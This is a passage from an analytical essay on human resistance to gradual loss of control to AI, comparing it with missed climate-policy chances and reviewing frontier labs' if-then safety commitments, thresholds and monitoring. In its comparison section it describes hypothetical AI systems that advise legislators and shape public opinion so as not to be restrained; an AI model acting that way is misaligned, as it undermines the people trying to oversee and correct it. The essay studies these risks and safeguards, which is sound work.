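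Jedlička points out that many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the weavers did. They can also vote, as few of the weavers could, which gives them better ways to press their case.

### Does competition leave people a choice?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to it. Weaker versions accept that society also influences technology. Many historians and sociologists reject determinism because they find people with competing plans making decisions when they study an invention closely. Jedlička agrees with them, citing a comparison in which inventors open a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

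Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, worked out a middle position in 2015. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A community can ignore a new technology for a time, but once a rival benefits from it, the community comes under pressure to adopt it too. *Anarchy as Architect* describes the same pressure between states.

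Dafoe thinks the two schools disagree partly because they work at different scales. A researcher who follows one workshop for a year sees people making choices, while a researcher who compares civilisations over centuries sees them develop in similar ways. Both explanations can be true, just as wind causes ripples on the sea and the Moon causes tides.

His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who brought gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how far Japan really gave firearms up. The policy lasted about 200 years, partly because the sea made Japan hard to invade. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within about 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and Japan's new rulers set out to learn Western industry as fast as they could. The shoguns made a real choice, but foreign powers determined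 when it ended.

A country that restricted AI on its own would probably have much less time before competition forced it to relent, since leading developers are only months apart. But Dafoe's mechanism requires a rival who stays outside the restriction, so it wouldn't operate if every serious competitor accepted the same limit.

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argues in a 2025 blog post, *The future of AI is already written*, that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed", to a first approximation, by physical constraints and economic incentives. It cites civilisations that invented writing, metalworking and bureaucracy without any contact with each other. It also argues that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were available instead, but many countries built nuclear weapons because they had no substitute. Mechanize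 expects AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that only assists them, and concludes that somebody will build it. On this view, people can delay such a technology but can't give it up, and their only real choice is whether to hasten it or leave that to others.

Luke Drago, who co-founded another technology company, Workshop Labs, quotes the post at length in *Technocalvinism* and replies to it. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts, so a society can know about a useful technology and not use it. He also thinks the theory can't be disproved, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up wasn't important enough to count. The wheel is a good counterexample to the claim that every society ends up with the same technology, but it doesn't show that a society could keep refusing a technology that gave its rivals a large advantage.

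Kulveit, whose account Jedlička criticises as deterministic, rejects Mechanize's argument too. He says Mechanize denies agency altogether and ignores the possibility that humanity could get better at acting together. A civilisation that acted intentionally could choose which technologies to develop. His pessimism about gradual disempowerment therefore depends on how badly people coordinate now, which could change.

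### Pushback in the autumn of 2026

Three events of 2026 offer a small test of these views. A restriction redirects a trend if it stays in place after people fix the problem that prompted it, but only delays the trend if the technology then returns as before.

On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, Fortune reported. This looks like a delay. California was objecting to unsafe driving in particular circumstances, not deciding whether machines should replace drivers, and Waymo can answer that objection with better software.

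School restrictions could last longer. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that in September New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. If the worry is that AI does pupils' thinking for them, a more capable model doesn't remove it. School districts also face less competition than companies, so Dafoe's view suggests they have more freedom to refuse AI. But a moratorium is temporary, and pupils can still use AI at home.

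The November midterm elections could have the widest effect. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reported that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, and judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The contest between these groups resembles the mobilisation and counter-mobilisation that Jedlička describes. But AI apparently decided few votes outside some local contests, and President Trump would still have to sign any law. The new Congress may face a decision point in 2027, and a federal law could bind all American companies at once, though not their foreign rivals.

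So far none of the three has clearly redirected the spread of AI. It is too early to conclude that they can't, since even the Gauge Act's effect took decades to become clear.

### Ways in which resistance could fail

Kulveit and Christiano could accept that people will protest, perhaps on a large scale, and still expect humanity to lose control. One reason is that the protests may have the wrong target. Voters angry about electricity bills might win a law that makes data centres pay for their own power. The voters' bills would fall, but companies and governments would keep delegating decisions to AI. Christiano expects badly aimed reforms of this kind.

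Companies and governments could also buy off the resistance, as automated organisations do in Critch's stories with retirement packages, cars and yachts. Jedlička suggests that redistribution or protected jobs might prevent a radical movement from forming, and presents this as a peaceful way out of the conflict. For Kulveit, it could be part of the problem, because people who live on state payments lose leverage.

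If resistance succeeds in one place, competitors elsewhere may still defeat it. In Christiano's story, cautious governments fall behind, as Tokugawa Japan did. An international agreement could prevent this, but to get one, protesters would have to win in several countries at about the same time, including some that suppress protest.

Resistance also loses force as institutions stop needing people, since a strike can't stop a factory that has no workers. Jedlička's best answer is that people can resist before then. He uses "social singularity" for a break in social life that happens before very advanced AI exists, because people expect it to arrive. Their expectations become strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments regulate it. If people act on a forecast while their work and votes still count, they may prevent what it predicts. Hollywood's screenwriters did this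 on a small scale in 2023, when they went on strike partly over AI and won limits on its use while the studios still needed them.

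## Missed chances in climate policy as a comparison

Jedlička hopes that people who act early on a forecast can prevent what it predicts. Climate change is the best-documented case in which people had a good forecast and did too little. By 1979 scientists had a sound estimate of how much warming carbon dioxide (CO2) would cause, yet emissions kept rising through millions of ordinary purchases and investments. Writers have since named several moments when a few people might have changed course, including the Charney report of 1979, James Hansen's testimony of 1988, the Noordwijk conference of 1989 and a US Senate resolution of 1997.

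### Two warnings, in 1979 and 1988

In 1979 President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked the US National Academy of Sciences whether predictions of global warming were sound. A group under the meteorologist Jule Charney concluded that doubling atmospheric CO2 would probably warm the planet by about 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. In a foreword to the group's report, Verner Suomi warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

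Press had asked a scientific question, so the group recommended no policy and nobody had to vote on its findings. Carter and Congress made a related decision in 1980, when they set up a corporation to subsidise synthetic fuels. These fuels were made largely from coal and oil shale, and they release more CO2 than ordinary oil. Carter and Congress had the authority to spend the money on saving energy instead, but they thought they were deciding how to import less oil. Refusing to set up the corporation would also have changed little, because oil prices fell and it closed in 1986.

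Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told a Senate committee on 23 June 1988 that he was 99% confident the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. He could raise the issue, but Congress had to decide what to do about it. That summer Senator Tim Wirth, who had helped to arrange the hearing, introduced a bill with a goal of cutting American CO2 emissions by 20% by 2000. Congress did not pass it. At the time, the United States produced a little over a fifth of the world's CO2 from fossil fuels, so meeting the goal would have lowered the world total by 4% to 5%. It might have lowered it further by encouraging other countries to make cuts, but nobody can calculate by how much.

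### The missing date at Noordwijk

George H. W. Bush promised during his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In November 1989, ministers from about 70 countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, where many industrialised countries wanted to stabilise their CO2 emissions by 2000.

William Reilly, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, was to lead the American delegation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meeting Under a Cloud*, he recommended at a White House meeting that the United States discuss a goal of stabilising the atmosphere by the end of the century. He also wanted the country to host the first talks on a climate convention. Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, and his science adviser, Allan Bromley, opposed both ideas, and only the State Department supported Reilly.

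The ministers' declaration, reprinted in the UN General Assembly's *Protection of Global Climate for Present and Future Generations of Mankind* (1989), has no agreed date for stabilising emissions. Industrialised countries promised to stabilise them "as soon as possible", at levels to be considered later, and the year 2000 appears only as the view of "many industrialized nations". Yet in the same document the ministers welcomed a commitment to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, by 2000. A deadline was easier to accept for CFCs because a small number of companies made them and substitutes were on the way.

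Of the four candidates, Noordwijk comes closest to a decision point. Bush had the authority, his officials had argued over the question, and his own environment chief had proposed an alternative. But it is much less clear that the outcome depended on his answer. The declaration was not binding, so a date in it would not have been either. Industrialised countries did accept a non-binding aim in the 1992 climate convention of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but American emissions in 2000 were about 14% above the 1990 level.

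Bush probably had a better chance to change the outcome in the negotiations for that convention. A British minister told Parliament that the ministers at Noordwijk had unanimously agreed to start them early (Hansard, 1989). When the negotiations opened in 1991, European countries wanted specific targets and timetables, like those in the Montreal Protocol on ozone. The United States rejected them, largely because of the projected economic effects, according to *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*. A binding target would still have needed the Senate's consent.

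### Ninety-five votes to none

Governments were due to meet in Kyoto in December 1997 to agree limits on emissions. On 25 July that year, the US Senate gave its view of binding targets in the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which passed by 95 votes to 0, with five senators not voting (US Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997).

In *S. Res. 98* (1997), the US Senate said that the United States should not sign an agreement limiting the emissions of industrialised countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. It also said the country should not sign an agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

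The resolution was non-binding, as an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997) pointed out. But ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. Even if the five absent senators had all supported a treaty that failed the resolution's conditions, 62 of the other 95 would have had to change their minds, whereas in *AI 2027* two people changing their votes would have been enough to change the outcome.

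Robert Byrd, one of the resolution's two main sponsors, said in a statement in the Congressional Record that he feared the treaty would hurt American industry and still do too little about a "looming threat" to the environment. Senators could support the resolution whether they wanted no treaty at all or one that also bound China.

No single senator could have changed the result, but others had more influence. President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. Two years before the vote, governments meeting in Berlin had also chosen to exempt developing countries from new commitments. Insisting on such commitments might have won over some senators, but it might also have ended the talks, because developing countries argued that richer ones had caused most of the problem and should act first.

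### Rich's case for the decade to 1989

The novelist and journalist Nathaniel Rich argues that the real chance came earlier. His *Losing Earth* filled an issue of the *New York Times Magazine* in August 2018 and drew on more than 100 interviews, according to The New Republic. In the book that followed, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, he writes that "we had an excellent chance" between 1979 and 1989. He says the major powers came "within several signatures" of endorsing a binding framework to cut emissions.

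Rich's main evidence is that both parties took climate change seriously until the late 1980s, as he told Michigan Public (2019). The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, then began paying scientists to write articles questioning the science, and the Republican Party gradually changed its position.

Several critics think Rich leaves out existing opposition. They point to industry efforts to spread confusion from the 1980s on, as Mother Jones (2018) reported, whereas Rich presents the companies as willing partners in the early years. The sociologist Robert Brulle, quoted in Bookforum's *Wonk Quixote*, objects that Rich relies on the companies' official statements and "neglects their political actions". Robinson Meyer of *The Atlantic* found that the evidence in the magazine article contradicted its conclusions, since Rich repeatedly described the Reagan administration,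 in office for eight of the ten years in question, trying to thwart climate science and policy. Meyer and two other journalists agreed that Rich should have written more about the industry and the Republican Party, according to the Pulitzer Center.

Kate Aronoff makes a different objection in The Nation's *What the 'New York Times' Climate Blockbuster Missed*, that Rich's story shows American failures rather than global ones. Her description identifies particular people who had a choice to make, including Bush and Sununu, whereas saying that "we" failed as a civilisation identifies nobody. The narrower description has a weakness, though, because an American decision would not have bound other countries.

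Rich's phrase "binding framework" also fits poorly with the Noordwijk text, in which the ministers agreed to negotiate a convention. Even a firmer declaration would have left binding commitments to later talks.

The New York Review of Books reviewer takes a middle position, arguing that limiting emissions was harder in the 1980s than Rich suggests, but that alliances were unsettled and people were far more open to changing their minds. That is enough for a critical juncture, a period when choices matter much more than before or after. If a determined effort had a 10% chance of producing binding American targets in 1989 and a 1% chance in 1997, 1989 would have been by far the better opportunity, even though failure was likely in both years. The evidence supports the claim that the chance was better in 1989, but not that it was excellent.

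### How hindsight changes the picture

People who know how a story ended judge its earlier stages differently. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975, in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*. He gave people a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who didn't know the result gave a British victory a chance of about 34% on average, while those told that the British won gave it about 57%. In a second experiment, he asked readers who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

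Fischhoff also found that the outcome people heard about changed which facts they considered relevant. This may explain much of the Charney report's later fame. A historian who knows about the warming singles out the report, but Carter's officials in 1979 also had warnings about oil shortages, inflation and the Soviet Union.

In a 2012 review of later research, Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs separated two beliefs that hindsight encourages: that people could have foreseen the outcome, and that it had to happen. In the argument over *Losing Earth*, the first belief helps Rich, because it makes Bush and Sununu look as if they ignored an obvious danger. The second helps critics who think there was little chance of success, because it makes Bush and Sununu's failure look certain. Pointing out hindsight bias therefore doesn't settle the dispute in favour of either side.

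Records from before the outcome are a better guide than memory to whether anyone saw an alternative at the time. The *Los Angeles Times* reported Reilly's proposal and the opposition to it before the Noordwijk conference met, so somebody did see one.

Imagining the other outcome in detail also helps. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that hindsight bias shrank when people explained how a different result could have come about. For Noordwijk to have turned out differently, Bush would have had to accept the date, Congress to pass a fuel tax or strict efficiency rules, and later governments to keep them. If each step had an even chance, the chance of all three was 1 in 8.

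### What each year of waiting adds

The failure can also be described without any turning point, as a task that becomes harder every year. Suppose the world can emit another 800 billion tonnes of CO2 before it passes some temperature limit, and currently emits 40 billion a year. If emissions fall by the same percentage every year, all future emissions add up to roughly this year's emissions divided by that percentage. Staying within the limit therefore requires a yearly cut of about

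r = E / (B − E × t)

where E is yearly emissions, B is the amount still allowed at the start and t is the number of years that pass before cuts begin. With no delay, the cut is 40/800, or 5% a year. It rises to 6.7% after five years of waiting, 10% after ten and 20% after fifteen. After twenty years there is nothing left to emit. No year in this series is a turning point, but waiting costs more each time.

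The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates the real figures in its yearly Emissions Gap Reports. *Slash emissions now or face climate disaster, UN warns* (Galey and Hood, 2019) gives its estimates for emissions cuts starting in 2010, and UNEP (2019) gives those for cuts starting in 2020. The newest figures are in the summary of the October 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

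| Cuts begin | Goal | Cut needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2 °C | 0.7% |
| 2020 | 2 °C | 2.7% |
| 2010 | 1.5 °C | 3.3% |
| 2020 | 1.5 °C | 7.6% |
| 2025 | A peak of 1.7–1.8 °C, then back to 1.5 °C by 2100 | 5.7% |

Ten years of delay more than doubled the yearly emissions cut needed to limit warming to 1.5 °C, from 3.3% to 7.6%. Cuts at the lower rate would have roughly halved emissions over twenty years, whereas after the delay emissions had to more than halve in ten.

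The last figure is lower only because the goal is looser. UNEP now considers it impossible to keep warming below 1.5 °C, or to exceed it by less than 0.1 °C. Even the path with the smallest possible overshoot passes well above 1.5 °C first. That path requires countries to cut emissions by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, compared with 2025. Their current pledges, even if fully carried out, would cut them by 5–8% and 11–15% by those dates, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. The path also relies on removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century, about eight years of current emissions, and nobody knows whether that is feasible.

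So one point of no return has passed, without a vote or disaster to show when. In a September 2026 report, UNEP for the first time called staying below 1.5 °C impossible instead of unlikely, according to Eos. Its October report replaced a path on which emissions cuts began in 2020 with one on which they begin in 2025. In 2035, countries' most ambitious pledges would fall 25 billion tonnes short of the old path but 16 billion short of the new one. UNEP explains the change, but a reader who compared only the headline gaps might think countries had made progress. The self-torturer makes a similar mistake when he compares each setting only with the last.

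Choices still matter after the missed target. UNEP's scientists stress that exceeding 1.5 °C is not a point of no return for the climate as a whole, Common Dreams reported. Another five years at current emission levels would add about 0.1 °C to the peak. Each fraction of a degree raises the risk of irreversible damage, for example to ice sheets and coral reefs. Governments can still limit this damage, even though they can no longer avoid all of it.

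### Lock-in and committed emissions

Waiting also lets people keep building things that are expensive to abandon, so changing course becomes steadily more expensive. In *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000), Gregory Unruh called this problem lock-in and argued that industrial economies had become locked into fossil fuels because their technologies and institutions had developed together.

Cars are a good example. As more people drive, governments build more roads, and oil companies open more filling stations. Developers then build suburbs that people can reach only by car. Universities train engineers for the car industry, and its workers and owners lobby for policies that protect it. Each of these makes cars more useful and railways less useful, so a country can come to depend on oil without anyone deciding that it should. Unruh called this combination of technologies and institutions a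 "techno-institutional complex", and he thought it could keep out cleaner technologies even when they made economic sense.

Researchers can measure part of this dependence as committed emissions, the amount that existing equipment will release if its owners run it for a normal lifetime. A coal plant that emits 4 million tonnes of CO2 a year and is expected to run for 40 years adds 160 million tonnes to committed emissions on the day it opens.

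In 2010, Steven Davis and two colleagues estimated that all existing equipment would emit about 496 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over its remaining life. They thought these emissions alone would cause warming of around 1.3 °C, so the equipment that would cause the most dangerous warming had not yet been built. In 2019, Dan Tong, Davis and others put the figure at about 658 billion tonnes. That was more than the 420 to 580 billion tonnes the world could then emit with a reasonable chance of staying within 1.5 °C.

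Over those years, power companies and their regulators approved one plant after another. They knew what they were deciding and often had alternatives, but any single plant added very little to the total. Committed emissions can still be avoided if an owner closes a plant early or a government pays for its closure, but every new plant makes that more expensive.

### What carries over to AI

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, notes that people took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and warns that "for AI, decades could be too long". Stuart Russell, who wrote the 2023 production web story with Critch, has likened the fossil fuel industry to a machine that pursues the wrong objective and outwits the people who try to stop it. Shulman thought nuclear war was a closer comparison than climate change.

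The causes of both climate change and gradual loss of control to AI are spread across many actors. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to UNEP. Many governments changed course, but the total still rose. Similarly, a few countries could keep people in important roles while the world as a whole delegated more to AI.

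Both problems also involve companies with a strong interest in continuing. In Rich's account, Exxon and Shell made honest efforts to understand climate change before the industry turned against regulation. His critics date the opposition earlier, but nobody disputes that it became fierce once binding limits looked possible. AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, before any law required it. The oil industry's history is a reason to expect that some of them will resist a limit that would cost them a large part of their revenue.

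Dependence can also grow with AI, though in a different form. Companies replace AI chips after a few years, while a coal plant can run for 40, so AI hardware creates less lock-in. Lost skills may create more. If the benefits office has handed its work to an AI system and its experienced staff have left, the director can switch the system off in a minute but may need years to train people to do the work. Her software contracts, budget and legal procedures will also depend on the system running. Unruh's emphasis on institutions as well as machines therefore fits AI well.

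### Where the comparison breaks down

UNEP can calculate the effect of delay because carbon is measurable. Scientists have recorded atmospheric CO2 at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958 and can estimate how much warming another tonne will cause. Nobody has a unit for human control, or knows how much of it society can lose before it can't recover. Researchers can say that delay probably makes AI harder to manage, but they can't give a figure like 3.3% or 7.6%. The climate games with a hidden threshold suggest that not knowing the limit will make cooperation harder.

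Measurement was not enough for climate policy, however. UNEP's *From “lost decade” of climate action, hope emerges* (2019) acknowledges that emissions grew by an average of 1.6% a year from 2008 to 2017, even though UNEP warned about the emissions gap nearly every year from 2010. Similarly, better indicators of human influence could show governments that they have a decision to make without giving them a reason to make it.

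Climate change has also been slow enough for people to fail and try again. The Paris Agreement came 18 years after Kyoto, and 47 years passed between the Charney report and UNEP's conclusion that the 1.5 °C limit was out of reach. Companies can hand work over to AI within months, as Anthropic did with about a quarter of its AI research. If an AI treaty failed as Kyoto did in the United States, there might be no time for a second one.

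Unlike carbon dioxide, an AI system could also learn which arguments persuade legislators not to restrict it. Fossil fuel companies hired lobbyists and questioned the science, but in Christiano's story, the very systems that people want to restrain advise legislators and shape public opinion. AI could also help with the response, for example by checking whether countries were keeping an agreement, if people had systems they could trust to do it.

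While governments delayed climate action, solar and wind power became the cheapest sources of electricity in most places, and UNEP reports that they have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. The necessary emissions cuts became steeper, but each tonne became cheaper to avoid. The alternative to delegating work to AI is usually to have people do it, and that becomes less competitive with delay because people don't become cheaper or faster as AI improves. A government that waits ten years to bring back human caseworkers will probably find that AI costs less than before and that fewer people remember how to do the job.

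## Preparation before the danger as the place of choice

A government that wants its human caseworkers back after ten years of automation may find that it made the real choice when it let them go. Some writers think people settle much of a gradual loss of control this way, through early decisions that determine what is possible later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the point in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. One of his scenarios is a slow decline in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or core values. Bostrom thought this decline could matter for policy even if it took a long time, because choices made soon might determine whether people can avoid it at all.

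### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why early choices are hard to make well. People can change a new technology cheaply, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. People could see the dust and fix it, but they couldn't have justified restricting cars because of traffic jams and suburbs that didn't exist yet.

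Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million to build into a new technology and $10 million to add ten years later. If there is a 20% chance that people will need it, waiting costs $2 million on average, so building it in now is cheaper. But people may not know which safeguard they will need. If one of twenty possible harms will occur and each requires its own safeguard, preparing for all of them costs $20 million, while waiting to see which one occurs costs $10 million.

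Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies and arrangements that people can correct later. In the example, a single measure that worked against all twenty harms would be worth up to $10 million. The ability to switch a system off while keeping the service running comes close to this. For AI, this favours preparation that keeps many later choices open, because such preparation doesn't depend on predicting the exact failure.

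### Which of A's answers preparation would remove

At the end of *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky lists four kinds of preparation: alignment research, shared standards with monitoring, strong security, and a careful AI project among the leading ones. These preparations would change the argument between A, the executive who wants to build the next model, and B, the colleague who wants caution.

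| B's request | A's answer | Preparation that would weaken the answer | What A could still say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back the next model until the risk is low | A less cautious company would go ahead | Cheap safety measures that every company can afford, or a careful company with a lead of several months | The measures already in place are enough |
| Ask the government to regulate everyone | Other countries would catch up | Standards that several countries enforce, with monitoring of large AI projects | Some countries will cheat |
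| Protect the model from foreign spies | Better security takes too long | Security methods that researchers have developed in advance | No company can keep out the most capable states alone |
| Spend more on safety research | The company has to stay ahead | Rules that make safety a condition of doing business | The company already meets the rules |

Alignment research would make the most difference, because it would make precautions easier to take. In the story, B can only ask the company to wait for speculative research. If that research had already succeeded, B could ask A to add "some relatively cheap bells and whistles" to the next training run and do a few extra tests. A could no longer dismiss everything B suggests as expensive, difficult and speculative. Karnofsky has three main hopes for this research. People might learn to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. They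 might build limited systems, such as ones that pursue only short-term results. Or they might use AI systems to criticise and supervise one another.

Shared standards would deal with A's fear of falling behind. Karnofsky compares them to the Clean Air Act. Few companies would delay a product to reduce pollution, but once the law requires every company to do so, it becomes part of running a profitable business. He imagines companies first promising not to build or release AI systems they can't show to be safe. New companies would feel pressure to make the same promise, and governments would later write it into regulations and treaties. Governments could watch for large undeclared AI projects, much as the United States watches for nuclear weapons programmes. As an example of a company's promise, he cited Google's 2018 statement that it would not design AI for weapons. Google withdrew it in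 February 2025, before any law had made it binding.

A's answer on security would be the hardest to remove. Anthropic's (2026) post explaining changes to its safety policy cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting models from theft. RAND considers the highest level of protection "currently not possible" and expects companies to need help from the national security community to reach it. A government would therefore have to be involved in this preparation from the start.

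A careful company with a long lead could do several of these things itself. It could use the time to do safety research and publish the results. It could also offer competitors a share of its profits in exchange for enough oversight to stop them releasing dangerous systems. Karnofsky concedes that being careful may conflict with staying in the lead. To get months ahead, a company has to behave like A for years, and its staff and investors may then expect it to continue.

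### Preparing institutions as well as AI systems

Karnofsky's remedies mainly make AI systems safer and companies more careful. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every AI system did its job properly, so they also want to prepare institutions. Some of their proposals would have governments limit AI directly by restricting AI ownership of assets, keeping AI systems out of some markets, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work in important sectors. They expect these measures to serve mostly as stopgaps.

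A stopgap is useful if people do something with the time it buys. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using it to strengthen human influence, with proposals such as:

- faster and more representative democratic procedures
- requirements that AI-written laws and decisions stay understandable to people
- AI "delegates" that argue for a person's interests and keep up with automated negotiations
- better tools for forecasting and for collective bargaining.

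One forecasting tool is the conditional prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen if a policy passes and get their money back if it doesn't. Suppose traders see a 60% chance that labour's share of GDP will stay above 50% if a country taxes AI, and a 45% chance if it doesn't. Legislators then have an estimate of the tax's effect before they vote, though only a rough one, because a country that passes such a tax probably differs in other ways from one that doesn't.

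These proposals share a weakness with the problem they address. A tenant whose AI delegate negotiates her rent may stop checking what it agrees to, just as the driver stopped checking her directions. Kulveit and colleagues also want basic research, which they call "ecosystem alignment", on how people could keep meaningful influence in a society that uses very capable AI throughout its institutions. Until someone can describe a society where people keep that influence, it is hard to know which preparations lead towards it.

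### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to respond in a stated way if a stated thing happens. An AI company might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it without certain protections. This partly avoids the Collingridge dilemma, because the company chooses its response early, while that is easy, and carries it out only if the evidence appears.

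Setting a threshold in advance also creates a decision point in a gradual trend. A model's knowledge of biology improves a little with each version, and no version is obviously the one to stop at. With a threshold, somebody has to say whether the new model has crossed it, and everyone involved knows what should happen if it has. The company, like the self-torturer who picks a setting in advance, chooses its limit before it has a finished model and impatient customers.

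Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was built around such commitments, in September 2023. The policy defined the safeguards for its next level of danger in detail and deliberately left the later levels largely undefined. Anthropic hoped that the policy would force its own staff to finish safeguards on time and that competitors would copy it. It also hoped that if a model crossed a threshold, this would be evidence it could use to persuade governments to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share.

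OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The company promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards to require. Senior management can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

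### What became of the commitments

| Commitment | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse | Kept, and in force since May 2025 |
| Anthropic: a pause in training if safeguards fall behind | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Anthropic: an in-house method of finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards, as good as its public bug bounty, by January 2027 | Finished in October 2026 |
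| OpenAI: safeguards during the development of any Critical model | Applied to Astra from August 2026 |

Anthropic's original policy promised that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). When the company removed this promise, it argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). A gives B much the same answer.

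Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the more flexible policy as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens when he hears them. A commitment to pause is meant to work in the same way, and it fails if the company can drop it whenever the pressure grows.

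Anthropic also had reasons that B might accept. One was the "grey zone" Karnofsky described, which longer studies did not clear up because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Another was that one company might not have been able to build some of the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic says it could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now publishes safety goals, grades its own progress, and issues a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

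The policy has kept changing. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows four more versions by July 8, less than five months after the February rewrite. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is sensible, since a threshold written in 2023 may not suit a 2026 model. But a company that can change a threshold as it approaches it is not bound by it in the way a competitor or the public might assume. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, and that it now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic itself.

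On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its threshold for AI help that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Unusually, it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. A threshold that can be met by a forecast gives people more time to prepare than one that requires a finished model, but it also depends more on the company's own judgement, which outsiders can't easily check.

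OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model is the clearest case of a trigger that worked. On August 7 the company decided that Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. It then began monitoring all use of the model with tools, and many Astra jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, OpenAI reported. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a job needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that the model met the threshold, the first to do so. OpenAI had decided in its framework what to do before it had a model to protect. But the attack on Hugging Face came only weeks before OpenAI tightened its security, so the company might have done so without any framework.

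The promises Anthropic kept mostly required money and effort, and it describes the cost of its biological safeguards as reasonable. Keeping the promise it dropped could have put it behind its competitors. This supports Karnofsky's view that companies will reliably choose caution only once it requires little sacrifice. OpenAI's response to Astra is a partial exception, since it caused expensive delays.

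Anthropic still slows down at times. In late November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause chosen at the time may protect people just as well as one promised years before. But competitors can't count on it in advance, so it does less to reassure them that they can slow down too.

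Laws have made part of this system harder to abandon. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and OpenAI (2026) has set out how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. Companies still choose most of their own thresholds under these laws. OpenAI has since proposed shared limits. Every developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*.

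### OpenAI's reviews and its halt system

A company can also prepare by requiring someone to make a decision at fixed points, whatever a model can do. OpenAI described such a procedure on November 18. It divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff, and release to customers. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

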